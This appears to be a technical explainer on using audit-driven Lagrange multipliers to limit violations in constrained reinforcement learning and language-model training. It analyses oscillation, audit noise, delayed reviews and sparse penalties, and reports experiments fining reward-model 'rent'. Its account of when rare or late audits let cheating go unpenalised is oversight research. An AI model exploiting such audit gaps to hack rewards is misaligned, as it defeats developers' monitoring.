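Substituting x = e^(rt) gives r² + Ar + αb² = 0, whose solutions are complex when A² < 4αb². In that case x swings past the limit and back with a period of 2π/√(αb² − A²/4), and the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−At/2). If A² is at least 4αb², x returns to the limit without oscillating.

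Platt and Barr report that when the designer multiplies g by a larger and larger constant, which has the same effect as raising α, the system begins to oscillate around the constraint. The oscillations then get faster, and convergence takes longer. The linear equation doesn't show the slower convergence, because its oscillations decay at the rate A/2 whatever α is. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* shows the oscillation in hardware, where stronger constraint forces make two voltages that should be equal oscillate around equality before they settle.

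There is no friction when the objective has no curvature. Platt and Barr used the method to decode noisy signals with a linear objective, and the system oscillated without settling. Constrained reinforcement learning can come close to this case, because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the frequencies with which the policy takes each action. In the bridge example, every extra crossing of the unsafe bridge earns the same 6 points. The running example has friction because its returns diminish.

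Real training also takes discrete steps, which can turn a steady oscillation into a growing one. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) repeats a known proof of this for a simple game in which one player chooses x to lower the product xy and the other chooses y to raise it. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, their squared distance from the solution at (0, 0) grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step. With η = 0.1, the squared distance doubles about every 70 steps, even without noise.

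Alternating updates prevent this growth by keeping the values bounded in games of this kind, as *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) points out. The running example alternates, because each policy step uses the new λ. But bounded values can still oscillate. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a two-state problem in which one action earns all the reward and the agent may choose it at most half the time. Even with a table of values instead of a neural network, the standard method kept oscillating around the limit.

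### How slow the policy has to be

So far in the running example, the policy has moved straight to its best response, p = 1/λ². Suppose instead that each update closes a fraction 1/T of the gap between the policy's current violation rate and that best response, so that T is the policy's response time in updates.

Near λ* = 10, the best-response rate falls by s = 2/λ³ = 0.002 for each unit that λ rises. If u is the excess p − d, the same steps as before give

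u″ + u′/T + (ηs/T)u = 0.

The friction is now 1/T, so λ oscillates when T > 1/(4ηs). The quantity 1/(ηs) is the settling time, the number of updates that λ needs to close about two thirds of its gap to λ* when the policy responds at once. λ therefore oscillates if the policy's response time is more than a quarter of the settling time. With η = 10, the settling time is 50 updates and the threshold is 12.5 updates. The convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues assumes that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, which excludes this case.

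Now take a policy with T = 50 that sits exactly at the limit. The gain from violations rises a little, so that λ* goes up by 1. The linear equation gives the following path back:

| Step size η | Highest excess over the 1% limit | How far λ overshoots the new λ* | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 points | no overshoot | no oscillation |
| 10 | 0.11 points | 0.16 | 360 updates |
| 100 | 0.05 points | 0.60 | 100 updates |
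| 1,000 | 0.02 points | 0.85 | 31 updates |

As η increases, λ swings more but the violation rate swings less, because a faster multiplier corrects an excess before it grows large.

This resolves an apparent conflict with the experiments of Stooke and colleagues. The criterion A² < 4αb² suggests that a larger step size makes oscillation worse, but when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal among hazards, a larger multiplier step size made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller and finally removed them. The violation rate column in the table shows the same pattern. On a related task, they also examined the multiplier itself. A step size 100 times as large removed the cost oscillations, but the weight on cost jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations and the robot ended up with lower returns. A smooth cost curve is therefore weak evidence that the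 multiplier has settled.

### The quarter-cycle shift

In a plot from Stooke and colleagues, the cost peaks a quarter of a cycle before the multiplier. They identify this 90-degree shift as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. An integral controller acts on the running sum of past errors, as dual ascent does.

λ lags behind the violation rate because of its update rule. It rises as long as the rate is above the limit, and fastest when the rate is highest. The penalty therefore peaks when the rate has fallen back to the limit and the policy is already compliant, so violations keep falling well below the limit. λ then declines until the rate has climbed back to the limit, and by then the penalty is too weak to hold it there.

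Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which a paddle has to catch falling balls but may spend only a little time in the three leftmost columns. While λ was rising sharply, the agent caught the balls but spent too long in those columns. It stayed out of them while λ was dropping but ignored every ball that fell there, so neither policy solved the task.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes oscillation to multiplier adjustments that lag behind rapid shifts in the policy's safety behaviour, and adds that the problem gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state. A larger step size shortens the cycle but doesn't remove the lag, because λ still changes direction only when the cost crosses the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost has peaked. In a run of only 20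 training steps, Du and colleagues saw λ rise while the cost was above the limit and fall once the cost was below it. A single rise and fall is normal for a multiplier that starts too low, so it doesn't show that the system would have kept oscillating.

### Swings from audit noise

With an instantly responding policy and a moderate step size, the feedback loop has no cycle of its own. The audits can still keep λ moving. Let v be the distance λ − λ*, and let ε be the error in the measured rate p̂. Near λ* the true excess is −sv, so one update of dual ascent gives

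new v = v + η(−sv + ε) = (1 − ηs)v + ηε.

The first term pulls λ back towards λ*, and the second pushes it in a random direction. In the long run the two balance, and the variance V of the multiplier is the same before and after an update. If σ² is the variance of p̂ and the errors are independent, then

V = (1 − ηs)²V + η²σ²,

and solving for V gives

V = ησ²/(s(2 − ηs)) ≈ ησ²/(2s).

For 50 audits at a 1% violation rate, σ² is 0.000198. With η = 20, V is about 0.99, so λ has a standard deviation of about 1 around its target of 10.

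| Step size η | Standard deviation of λ, 50 audits | Violation rate within one standard deviation | Standard deviation of λ, 200 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.5 |
| 80 | 2.1 | 0.7% to 1.6% | 1.0 |

Quadrupling the number of audits has the same effect on this spread as dividing the step size by four. Reducing the step size requires no extra audits, but it makes λ respond four times as slowly.

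The random errors change from one update to the next, but λ changes more smoothly. With η = 20, a deviation in λ takes about 25 updates to shrink by two thirds, so a run of errors in the same direction leaves λ too high or too low for dozens of updates. On a plot, this looks like a slow, irregular wave.

In the running example, these oscillations reduce the average reward very little, by about 0.001 out of 0.2 at η = 20. But in roughly one update out of six, λ is below 9 and the policy violates in more than 1.2% of episodes, so a developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment can easily end up with a policy whose violation rate is above the limit.

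The formula requires both a fast policy and a multiplier well above zero. If λ often hits its floor, the floor cancels some downward steps but no upward ones. λ is then higher on average than a plain running sum would be, and the average violation rate is below the limit.

A policy with response time T multiplies the variance of λ by about 1 + Tηs, so a slower policy makes λ noisier. For T = 50 and η = 10, this factor is 2, and the standard deviation of λ rises from 0.7 to 1.0. Without noise, damping would end the oscillation after a cycle or two, but each unlucky batch of audits starts new swings, so the oscillation can last the whole run.

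### The sawtooth at a limit of 0.1%

At tighter limits, the noise makes λ follow a sawtooth pattern. With a limit of 0.1% and 50 audits per update, a clean update (one with no violations) lowers λ by 0.001η, while an update with one violation raises it by 0.019η, which takes 19 clean updates to undo. When the true violation rate equals the limit, 95% of updates are clean, so λ usually drifts down slowly between jumps.

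How much this matters depends on η. At a limit of 0.1%, λ* is about 31.6. With η = 10, a jump of 0.19 hardly changes the violation rate, but λ takes about 1,600 updates to settle. The developer has to raise η to about 316 for λ to settle in 50 updates, as in the original example. Each violation found then adds 6 to λ, and each clean update subtracts 0.32.

Suppose λ is at 31.6 when the auditors find a violation. It jumps to 37.6, and the true violation rate falls to 0.07%. In about one case out of eight, at least 40 clean updates follow. λ falls with each one, so the policy violates more often the longer the clean spell lasts. After 40 updates and 2,000 clean audits, λ has dropped to 25 and the true violation rate has risen to 0.16%.

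In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), one of the multipliers instead loses a fixed fraction of its value in every update without a violation. This also produces a sawtooth, but λ falls faster when it is high, so the violation rate need not settle at the chosen limit. Suppose λ in the running example loses 1% in each update without a violation and rises by 6 in each update with one. The violation rate then settles at about 0.1%. If the reward gained by violating doubles, the rate settles at about 0.16%, while dual ascent would return it to 0.1%.

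### A limit of zero

As the limit approaches zero, the downward steps of the sawtooth vanish. At d = 0, each update adds η times the measured rate, which is never negative, so λ never falls. Moskovitz and colleagues use this to argue informally that extreme limits rarely cause oscillation. The multiplier keeps growing until the cost dominates the policy's objective, so the policy does not alternate between pursuing reward and reducing cost. They also found that earlier researchers had chosen extreme limits for one set of benchmark tasks to avoid oscillations. Good results on those tasks are therefore weak evidence of how a method behaves at a limit of 1%.

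With this stability, the policy never becomes less cautious. In the running example, λ grows almost as fast as it does when the limit is 1% and auditors wrongly flag 1% of clean episodes. Starting from 10 with η = 10, it reaches about 67 after 10,000 updates, when the violation rate is 0.02% and the reward is 0.030.

λ never settles here because a few violations always remain profitable. In the bridge example it does stop. Once λ is above 6, the agent stays off the unsafe bridge, the audits find nothing more, and the agent gives up only the small reward from crossing it.

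Even then the multiplier can't come down again. If the model later learns to solve its tasks honestly and gains less from cheating, λ stays as high as the early violations pushed it. With 50 audits and η = 10, each false alarm also permanently adds 0.2 to λ. A developer who wants no violations at all may do better with a large enough fixed penalty, which also holds violations down but doesn't grow with each false alarm.

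### Telling the causes apart

The cleanest way to test whether the swings come from audit noise or a slow policy is to change the number of audits, n, while keeping η fixed. The height of swings caused by audit noise is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many audits should halve it. Swings caused by a slow policy in a noise-free loop do not depend on n.

| Change to training | Swings from audit noise | Swings from a slow policy |
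|---|---|---|
| Four times as many audits, same η | λ swings half as far | No change |
| Four times the step size, same audits | λ swings twice as far, for a quarter as long | The period is about half as long |
| Faster policy updates | Little change | The swings fade sooner or disappear |

The developer has to keep the step size η fixed during the first test. Quadrupling both the number of audits and η would leave the noise in λ about the same, and the developer might wrongly conclude that audits make no difference. The second test is less reliable in practice, because a larger η makes λ swing further in both cases and only the timing of the swings differs.

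If more audits halve the multiplier's swings but don't change their period, both causes are probably present, with noise restarting a cycle that would otherwise fade. In that case, more audits and a policy that adapts faster both help.

A developer can run this test without extra audits. With 50 audits per update, they can use only 12 or 13 of them to update the multiplier for a while and check whether λ swings about twice as far. The policy can still learn from all 50. The comparison needs many updates because λ moves slowly, so successive values are strongly correlated. In the running example with η = 10, 500 updates determine the standard deviation of λ to within about 22%, which is barely enough to detect a factor of two. λ* also has to stay roughly constant throughout, which it won't if the policy is still discovering new ways to cheat.

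Existing audit records can also help show whether the policy is cycling. A policy at the limit has about 25 violations in the 2,500 audits from each block of 50 updates. If the true violation rate were constant, the count per block would have a standard deviation of 5. Under audit noise alone, the standard deviation is slightly lower, about 4, because λ rises after an unlucky stretch and suppresses later violations. A real cycle between 0.5% and 1.5% that lasts several hundred updates would raise it to about 10. Counts of 12 in one block and 37 in another are therefore a sign that the policy itself is cycling.

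The quarter-cycle shift is of limited use as a test because λ is the running sum of the audit results, errors included. Whenever λ rises, the audited rate is above the limit on average, even if the true rate is not. An independent estimate of the true rate, such as the average score of a cost model that doesn't influence λ, avoids this problem. When λ peaks, the true rate is crossing the limit if a slow policy is in a feedback cycle, but is at its lowest if a fast policy is disturbed only by audit noise.

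Whatever the test, the developer should look at individual runs, because averages can hide oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker with a limit on its height. The average over several runs looked stable, but within a single run the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground. Summary statistics can also hide the cause. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows large variation in violations for PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks and attributes it to unsuitable initial values and learning rates. Its plots combine the costs of all episodes from five runs into one distribution with no time order, so they don't show whether the variation is a regular cycle or noise.

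Exact measurement, where possible, removes audit noise, but some randomness remains. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten demographic groups. They updated the multipliers once per pass through the data, using each group's rate over the whole training set. The constraint values were still noisy from one pass to the next, probably because the classifier learned from random batches of 512 examples. In reinforcement learning, training a policy on small batches would add similar noise to the true violation rate, and extra audits for the multiplier would not remove it.

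## Why the multiplier lags

Dual ascent raises the multiplier λ only after audits have found more violations than the limit d permits. When a policy starts to violate more often, the penalty stays too weak until enough extra violations have occurred to strengthen it. The update rule alone determines how many that takes.

### The summed excess

Because λ accumulates past excesses, K updates in which it stays above zero satisfy

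Σ (p̂ − d) = (λ_K − λ_0)/η.

The left side is the summed measured excess. Random audits are right on average, so multiplying by N, the number of episodes per update, gives the expected number of violations beyond those the limit permits:

excess violations = N(λ_K − λ_0)/η.

If λ hits its floor along the way, the true number is lower.

Suppose the reward from violating doubles in the running example, so that λ* rises from 10 to 20. With η = 20, the excesses must sum to 10/20 = 0.5 for λ to catch up. At 1,000 episodes per update, that is 500 excess violations, of which the auditors see about 25.

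The audit rate does not appear in the formula, so with η = 20, the 500 excess violations occur whether the developer audits 50 episodes per update or all 1,000. The total is the same if the gain doubles gradually. If λ* rises by 0.02 per update for 500 updates, λ can keep pace only if the violation rate stays 0.02/20 = 0.1 percentage points above the limit, which adds one excess violation per update, or 500 in total.

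The time that λ needs does depend on the reward curve. After the gain doubles, a policy that responds at once violates at the rate p = 4/λ², so λ rises by 20 × (4/λ² − 0.01) per update on average:

| λ | Violation rate | Updates since the gain doubled | Excess violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2.8% | 4 | 100 |
| 15 | 1.8% | 17 | 250 |
| 18 | 1.2% | 52 | 400 |
| 19 | 1.1% | 83 | 450 |

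The first half of the climb takes 17 updates. The next four units take 66, because λ rises more slowly as the excess shrinks.

The change shows up in the audits much sooner than this. After ten updates, the auditors have found about 14 violations in 500 audits, whereas a policy at the limit would average 5. Such a policy would reach 14 by chance less than once in 1,000 such periods, yet λ has only risen to about 13.6. A developer who watched the counts could raise λ by hand at that point.

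λ also lags on the way down. It can fall by at most ηd = 0.2 per update, however safe the policy has become. If the gain later returns to its original level, λ takes about 94 updates to fall from 20 to 11. At the start of that period, the policy earns only half the reward that the limit allows.

### Speed and noise

After a small disturbance, λ has a settling time of 1/(ηs) updates, where s is the fall in the violation rate per unit increase in λ. With η = 20 and s = 0.002, the settling time is 25 updates. Doubling the gain halves s and doubles the settling time to 50 updates, which is one reason the end of the climb is so slow.

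A larger step size shortens the settling time but also raises the variance of λ, V = ησ²/(2s), where σ² is the variance of the measured rate p̂. Multiplying the variance by the settling time gives

V × 1/(ηs) = σ²/(2s²).

The step size cancels out. With 50 audits at a 1% violation rate, σ² is 0.000198 and the product is about 25, so the developer can only choose between combinations like these:

| Step size η | Settling time | Standard deviation of λ | Excess violations if the gain doubles |
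|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 updates | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 25 updates | 1.0 | 500 |
| 80 | 6 updates | 2.1 | 125 |

Making λ both faster and steadier requires a smaller σ² or a larger s. With 200 audits per update, the product falls to about 6. The developer can then raise η to 80 while keeping the standard deviation near 1, so doubling the gain causes 125 excess violations instead of 500. If η stays at 20, the extra audits make λ steadier but no faster. A cost model that removes 71% of the variance would lower the product from 25 to about 7 without extra audits.

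A larger s means the violation rate changes more for a given change in λ. In language-model training with a penalty β on drift from a reference model, the formula for the best policy gives s = p(1 − p)/β, so a weaker penalty raises s. Doubling s cuts the product to a quarter.

However, a steadier λ does not always mean a steadier violation rate. The variance of the violation rate is s²V, and multiplying that by the settling time gives σ²/2, which does not depend on s. So for a given settling time, a more responsive policy reduces the swings in λ but leaves the swings in the violation rate the same size. Only more informative audits, which lower σ², make the violation rate steadier without lengthening the settling time.

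For rare violations, σ² is close to d/n, where d is the limit and n is the number of audits per update. To keep the standard deviation of the violation rate at a fraction r of the limit, the auditors must therefore find about 1/(2r²) violations per settling time. That is 12.5 violations for a standard deviation of 20% of the limit and 50 for 10%. With 50 audits per update and a 1% limit, the auditors find about one violation every two updates, so the settling times are 25 and 100 updates. With a 0.1% limit, they find one every 20 updates, and the settling times are 250 and 1,000 updates.

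### Why convergence proofs use a slow multiplier

Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier changes slowly, as some convergence proofs require, the policy may violate the constraint for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect.

Proofs of this kind typically use step sizes that shrink during training, with the multiplier's step size η shrinking faster, so that the ratio of η to the policy's step size tends to zero. This two-timescale condition makes the analysis easier by separating the policy's updates from the multiplier's. λ changes so slowly that the policy has time to reach its best response and stay close to it, so λ follows a simple path towards λ*. The shrinking steps also average out the noise in the audits.

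These conditions guarantee where training ends up, but they make λ increasingly slow to respond to changes. Suppose η is 2,000/k at update k, which gives 20 at update 100 and 2 at update 1,000. If the gain from violating doubles at update 100, λ reaches 19 at about update 230. If the gain doubles at update 1,000, λ doesn't reach 19 until about update 2,300, and about 5,700 excess violations occur before then, compared with 450 for a constant η of 20. The proofs assume that the problem stays the same, but a model may learn new ways to cheat late in training.

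A constant step size avoids this slowdown, but a slow policy still limits how large the step size can be. If the policy takes 50 updates to respond, the settling time must be at least four times as long, or 200 updates, to avoid oscillation, so η can be at most 2.5. If the gain doubles, the summed-excess formula then gives 4,000 excess violations.

### Late audit results

Human review can take hours or days, and training may continue in the meantime. Suppose every audit result arrives τ updates late and the policy responds to λ at once. Writing v for the gap λ − λ* and K for ηs, the rule becomes

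v′(t) = −K v(t − τ).

Trying v = e^(rt) gives r = −K e^(−rτ), which leads to two thresholds:

1. A smooth return to λ* needs a real solution r = −x, so that x e^(−xτ) = K. The left side is never larger than 1/(eτ). If Kτ is above 1/e, or about 0.37, λ oscillates.
2. A steady oscillation needs r = iω. The equation then requires ω = K and ωτ = π/2. If Kτ is above π/2, or about 1.57, the swings grow.

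Since the settling time is 1/K, λ starts to oscillate when the delay exceeds 0.37 settling times, and the oscillations grow when it exceeds 1.57. With η = 20, these thresholds are about 9 and 39 updates. At a delay of 39 updates, λ rises fastest just as it passes λ*, because the audit results arriving then date from when λ was lowest. It therefore overshoots λ* by as much as it had undershot.

A delay also amplifies audit noise. It multiplies the variance of λ by (1 + sin Kτ)/cos Kτ:

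| Delay in updates | Path back to λ* without noise | Standard deviation of λ with 50 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Smooth | 1.0 |
| 9 | Smooth, but only just | 1.2 |
| 20 | Fading oscillation | 1.6 |
| 30 | Slowly fading oscillation | 2.3 |
| 40 | Growing oscillation | No stable value |

With a delay of 20 updates, 600 excess violations occur between the doubling of the gain and the arrival of the first new audit result. The audit results for that period alone raise λ from 10 to 22. More excess violations occur while λ is rising, so λ peaks at about 25, when the violation rate is 0.6%. By the time the violation rate first returns to the limit, about 770 excess violations have occurred.

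Cutting η to 9 would make small disturbances fade without oscillation, but the excess violations after the gain doubles would sum to about 1,100. A developer who mainly wants fewer violations may prefer a larger η despite some overshoot.

Averaging p̂ over the last W updates has a similar effect to delaying it, because the results in the average have a mean age of about W/2 updates. With η = 20, oscillation starts at a window of about 16 updates, close to what a pure delay of half the window would predict. For longer windows, this approximation overstates the instability. The oscillations grow only when the window exceeds about 123 updates, whereas a pure delay of half that length would already be unstable. Averaging also removes little noise from λ, because each audit result still moves λ by the same total amount, spread over W updates.

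### Net and gross excess

In the example with late results, the violation rate eventually falls below the limit, so the summed excess drops from about 770 violations back to 500. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of counting violations. In soft violation, updates below the limit cancel updates above it, as in the summed excess. Hard violation counts only the updates above the limit. It can grow in proportion to the length of training even when soft violation is zero.

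For example, a policy with a violation rate of 1.5% in half its updates and 0.5% in the other half has no net excess over a 1% limit. It still commits 5 excess violations in every update at 1.5%, or 2,500 over 1,000 updates. These violations are acceptable only if the limit applies to the total over all of training, as with wear on a motor.

Small audit samples cannot measure hard violation directly. For a policy exactly at the limit, p̂ − d averages zero over many updates. But if the developer replaces every negative value with zero, the average becomes 0.6 percentage points, or 6 apparent excess violations per update, because the negative values from the 60.5% of updates in which the audits find nothing no longer cancel the positive values from the others.

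### Guarantees for the long-run average

The theory closest to late audits was developed for predictors that return a set of possible answers, such as all the pixels in a medical image that might belong to a tumour. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026), a threshold controls the size of the set, and raising it makes the set larger. The loss, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the correct answer the set misses, and its long-run average should equal a target. Whenever a loss becomes known, the threshold changes by η × (loss − target). This is dual ascent with late results, where the threshold corresponds to λ, the loss to a violation and the target to d.

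With T rounds and a longest delay of D, the average loss differs from the target by at most

B/(ηT) + (D + 1)/T,

where B is the threshold at which the set contains every possible answer. The bound holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. Its first term comes from the same identity as the summed excess, because the threshold can only move over a limited range. The second allows for the rounds whose losses are still unknown.

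If each update is a round, with B = 40, η = 20 and a delay of 20 updates, the bound after 1,000 updates is 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the 1% limit. It falls to 0.23 points after 10,000 updates. The delay term is large because the bound allows for the worst outcome in every pending round.

The proof assumes that the loss falls to zero as soon as the threshold reaches B, because the set then contains everything. Audited training does not satisfy this assumption. In the running example, the policy still commits some violations at every finite λ. The bridge example does have a level that eliminates violations, λ = 6, but a real agent would still need many updates to learn the other route, and late results would keep pushing λ up in the meantime. The bound therefore carries over only if λ can be shown in some other way to stay within a fixed range.

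### Results that never arrive

Wang and Simeone also consider a monitor that can keep only C cases open at a time and permanently loses the results of the others. This is a realistic model of a review team with a backlog. The monitor chooses cases at random and corrects for the lost results with inverse-propensity weighting. The delay part of the bound then shrinks in proportion to (D/T)^(C/(C+1)) instead of D/T.

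A capacity of about ln(T/D) is enough to recover the original rate. For T = 10,000 updates and a delay of D = 20, that is about six open cases instead of 21. But the constants are large, and with six cases the delay part of the bound is still 3.1 percentage points after 10,000 updates.

When delays can follow any pattern, the best design under the bound follows each chosen case for as long as the longest possible delay and ignores the other cases. In audits, this prevents a bias that can arise because confirming a violation may take longer than clearing a harmless episode. If half of all violations but no clean episodes are slow to review, and reviewers abandon slow cases, the effect is about the same as if audits missed half of all violations.

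*Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies the same kind of permanent loss but bounds regret, the extra loss compared with a fixed alternative. Wang and Simeone point out that low regret alone does not keep the long-run risk at its target.

### Guarantees for reward and violations together

Other work uses online convex optimisation to bound both regret and violations. In each round, the learner chooses a point from a convex set and later receives convex loss and constraint functions, which may change between rounds. Liu, Xiao and Zhang (2022), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Time-varying Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, analyse a multiplier method for the case where both functions arrive τ rounds late. Over T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to √(τT), and the summed excess at most in proportion to T^(1/2) τ^(3/2). For a fixed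 delay, the bounds on average regret and average excess per round therefore shrink to zero as T grows.

The proof extends the summed-excess identity. The excess in each round is at most the rise in λ divided by its step size, plus a term for how far the learner's decision has moved since the round the feedback came from. This second term accounts for acting on old information. An earlier bound, proportional to T^(3/4) τ^(1/4), has the better growth rate when the delay exceeds about T^(1/5) rounds. That threshold is only about 6 rounds for 10,000 updates, so a 20-update delay exceeds it.

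*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives a similar split for problems without constraints. It separates regret under delay into the regret of a learner without delay and a term for how much the learner's decisions drift while feedback is pending. For convex losses, the delay adds a term proportional to the square root of the total delay over all rounds, so a few very late results do little harm if most arrive promptly.

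These results fit audits poorly because the expected cost of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, and because an audit gives only one number for one episode rather than a whole constraint function. Ryabchenko and colleagues do cover learners that observe a single value per round, but their bound then contains T^(3/4) √k, where k is the number of parameters. For a million parameters and 10,000 rounds, this term is a million, or 100 per round, ignoring constants, which is too large to be informative about a cost that never exceeds 1.

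### Predicting the missing results

*Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses predicted gradients for rounds whose feedback is pending, then corrects for any error when the real gradients arrive. A delay of m rounds contributes a factor of (m + 1)^(3/2) to the regret bound, or about 96 for m = 20. If the predictions are perfect, though, regret stays below a constant no matter how long training lasts.

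A cost model could play a similar role in audited training. It would score every episode immediately, and the late audits would only correct its errors. A new kind of violation would then raise λ immediately if the model recognised it, but otherwise only after audits found it.

Abdullah and colleagues bound hard violation, and their algorithm sets the penalty from a running sum of the positive excesses. If each update used raw results from 50 audits, that sum would grow by 0.6 percentage points per update on average, even for a policy exactly at the limit, so noise alone would keep raising the penalty.

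### Avoiding the lag

Meeting the limit in every round requires stronger assumptions. In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) prove that this is possible if the learner starts from a known safe point, sees the full constraint function after each round, and faces constraints that change by at most δ between rounds. Their method tightens the limit by δ, so a decision that meets the tightened limit remains safe after the next change. They note that a large, abrupt change can make safety impossible to guarantee.

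For the multiplier, the doubled gain is such a change. The violation rate at λ = 10 jumps from 1% to 4% in one update, so δ would have to be at least 3 percentage points, which would make the tightened limit negative. A margin can help if the gain doubles over 500 updates, because the lag in λ then keeps the violation rate a steady 0.1 percentage points above the limit. Setting the limit to 0.9% would keep the average violation rate close to 1%, but the developer would have to know in advance how fast the gain was rising.

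*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) removes the running sum instead. Its multiplier λ is either zero or one large number, and the algorithm switches to the large number when even an optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the limit. λ therefore doesn't have to increase gradually, and the paper proves that hard violation grows only in proportion to about √T. The switch depends on a reliable estimate, however. With a 95% confidence bound on one batch of 50 audits, it would take at least three violations to show that the rate was above 1%. A policy with a 4% violation rate produces that many in only 32% of updates.

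## How rare penalties reach the policy

The multiplier λ affects the policy's update only by scaling the cost gradient, the direction in which violations become more likely. If auditors find no violations in a batch, every recorded cost is zero, which makes the cost gradient zero too. Even a correct λ then has no effect on the update.

In the running example, a policy at the 1% limit with λ = 10 should stay where it is, because the gain from violating and the penalty cancel on average. Count the push from reward towards more violations as +1. The 50 audits find half a violation on average, so each violation found has to contribute −2. Ignoring noise in the rewards, the net push is then:

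| Violations found in 50 audits | Chance | Net push towards violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | +1 |
| 1 | 30.6% | −1 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −3 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | −5 or lower |

In most updates, training pushes the policy towards more violations even though λ is exactly right. At a violation limit of 0.1%, the push is +1 in 95% of updates and −19 or lower in the other 5%.

A policy that takes small steps averages these pushes. With a response time of 50 updates, it averages over about 25 caught violations, which leaves an error of about 20%. But at η = 10, λ starts to oscillate once the response time exceeds 12.5 updates. Averaging also works only if the violations are similar, because a penalty mainly discourages episodes like the one that received it. If a policy at the limit has ten equally common ways to violate the constraint, audits catch each one only about once every 20 updates.

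PPO-Lagrangian is a partial exception because it divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. In a clean batch, a larger multiplier therefore slows the drift towards violations, but it slows task learning just as much.

### Integrator windup

If λ keeps rising while the policy can't respond, the penalty is too strong by the time it takes effect. Control engineers call this integrator windup. For example, a heater's controller may keep adding up the temperature error in a cold room even though the heater is already at full power. Once the room is warm, the accumulated error keeps the heater on too long.

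Clean batches do not cause windup in plain dual ascent if the same audits update λ and train the policy. In that case, λ rises only when auditors find a violation, and that violation also produces a cost gradient. Windup becomes possible when λ is updated with information that does not train the policy. For example, late audit results can still raise λ after the audited episodes have become too old to train on.

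Constraining an upper confidence bound on the violation rate can also raise λ while the policy is well within the limit. With 50 audits per update, λ rises by 0.48 even when every audit is clean. Suppose the gain from cheating has shrunk, and the policy violates in only 0.1% of episodes at λ = 10. On average, about 20 clean updates pass before auditors find a violation. By then λ is about 19 and the fine λ/q has risen from 200 to about 390, so that violation changes the policy almost twice as much as it would have at λ = 10.

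### Cost critics that underestimate

A cost critic can supply a gradient even when a batch has no recorded violations, because it predicts costs from what earlier audits found. The penalty then depends entirely on those predictions, which may be too low. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in both CPO and the PID method of Stooke and colleagues.

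They attribute this bias to minimising over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 0.01, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.005 too high or too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.005 in three cases out of four and 0.015 in the fourth, an average of 0.0075. A policy that picks the action with the lower estimate therefore looks, on average, 25% safer than it is. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the critic learns the cost of each state partly from its own estimate for the next state.

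Their method, MICE, adds an extra cost near states that were unsafe before:

1. A memory stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, in compressed form.
2. For each new state, MICE finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes the extra cost √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ)), where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ = 0.001. An identical state adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing.
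3. The critic learns from the ordinary cost plus β times this extra cost.
4. The weight β rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs measured in recent episodes and falls when they are above. It also shrinks over time, so that the estimates can converge to the true cost.

On eight simulated tasks with six runs each, MICE had far fewer constraint violations than the comparison methods and generally earned similar or higher rewards. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising every cost estimate by the same amount does not explain the benefit.

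In these experiments, the environment reported the cost of every step without error. With 50 audits per update, most updates would add nothing to the memory when the policy is at the constraint limit, and an audit of a whole episode would not identify the unsafe state. Step 4 could make the problem worse. When the audits in a batch find no violations, the measured cost is zero and the critic appears to overestimate, so MICE would lower β while the critic is the only source of a penalty.

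### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Three papers from September and October 2026 test partial audits in language-model training. Wang et al. and Li et al. use fixed fines, and Moya et al. analyse a correction of constant strength. None reports an experiment in which rare audits drive an adaptive multiplier, so any conclusions they support about λ are inferences.

Wang and colleagues tested whether larger fines can make up for fewer audits. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using scores from a learned reward model. An audit replaced the learned score with the average score from two larger reward models, which served as the true score. It also subtracted a fine of F times the amount by which the response's rent (the learned score minus the true score) exceeded a tolerance. Before training, 10% of the model's responses exceeded this tolerance.

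The audit rate times F was always 1, so every setting had the same expected fine. Each run had 600 updates of 512 responses. Two judge models then compared the final model's responses with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

| Audits | F | Win rate against the starting model | Share of the score gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
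| Random, 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
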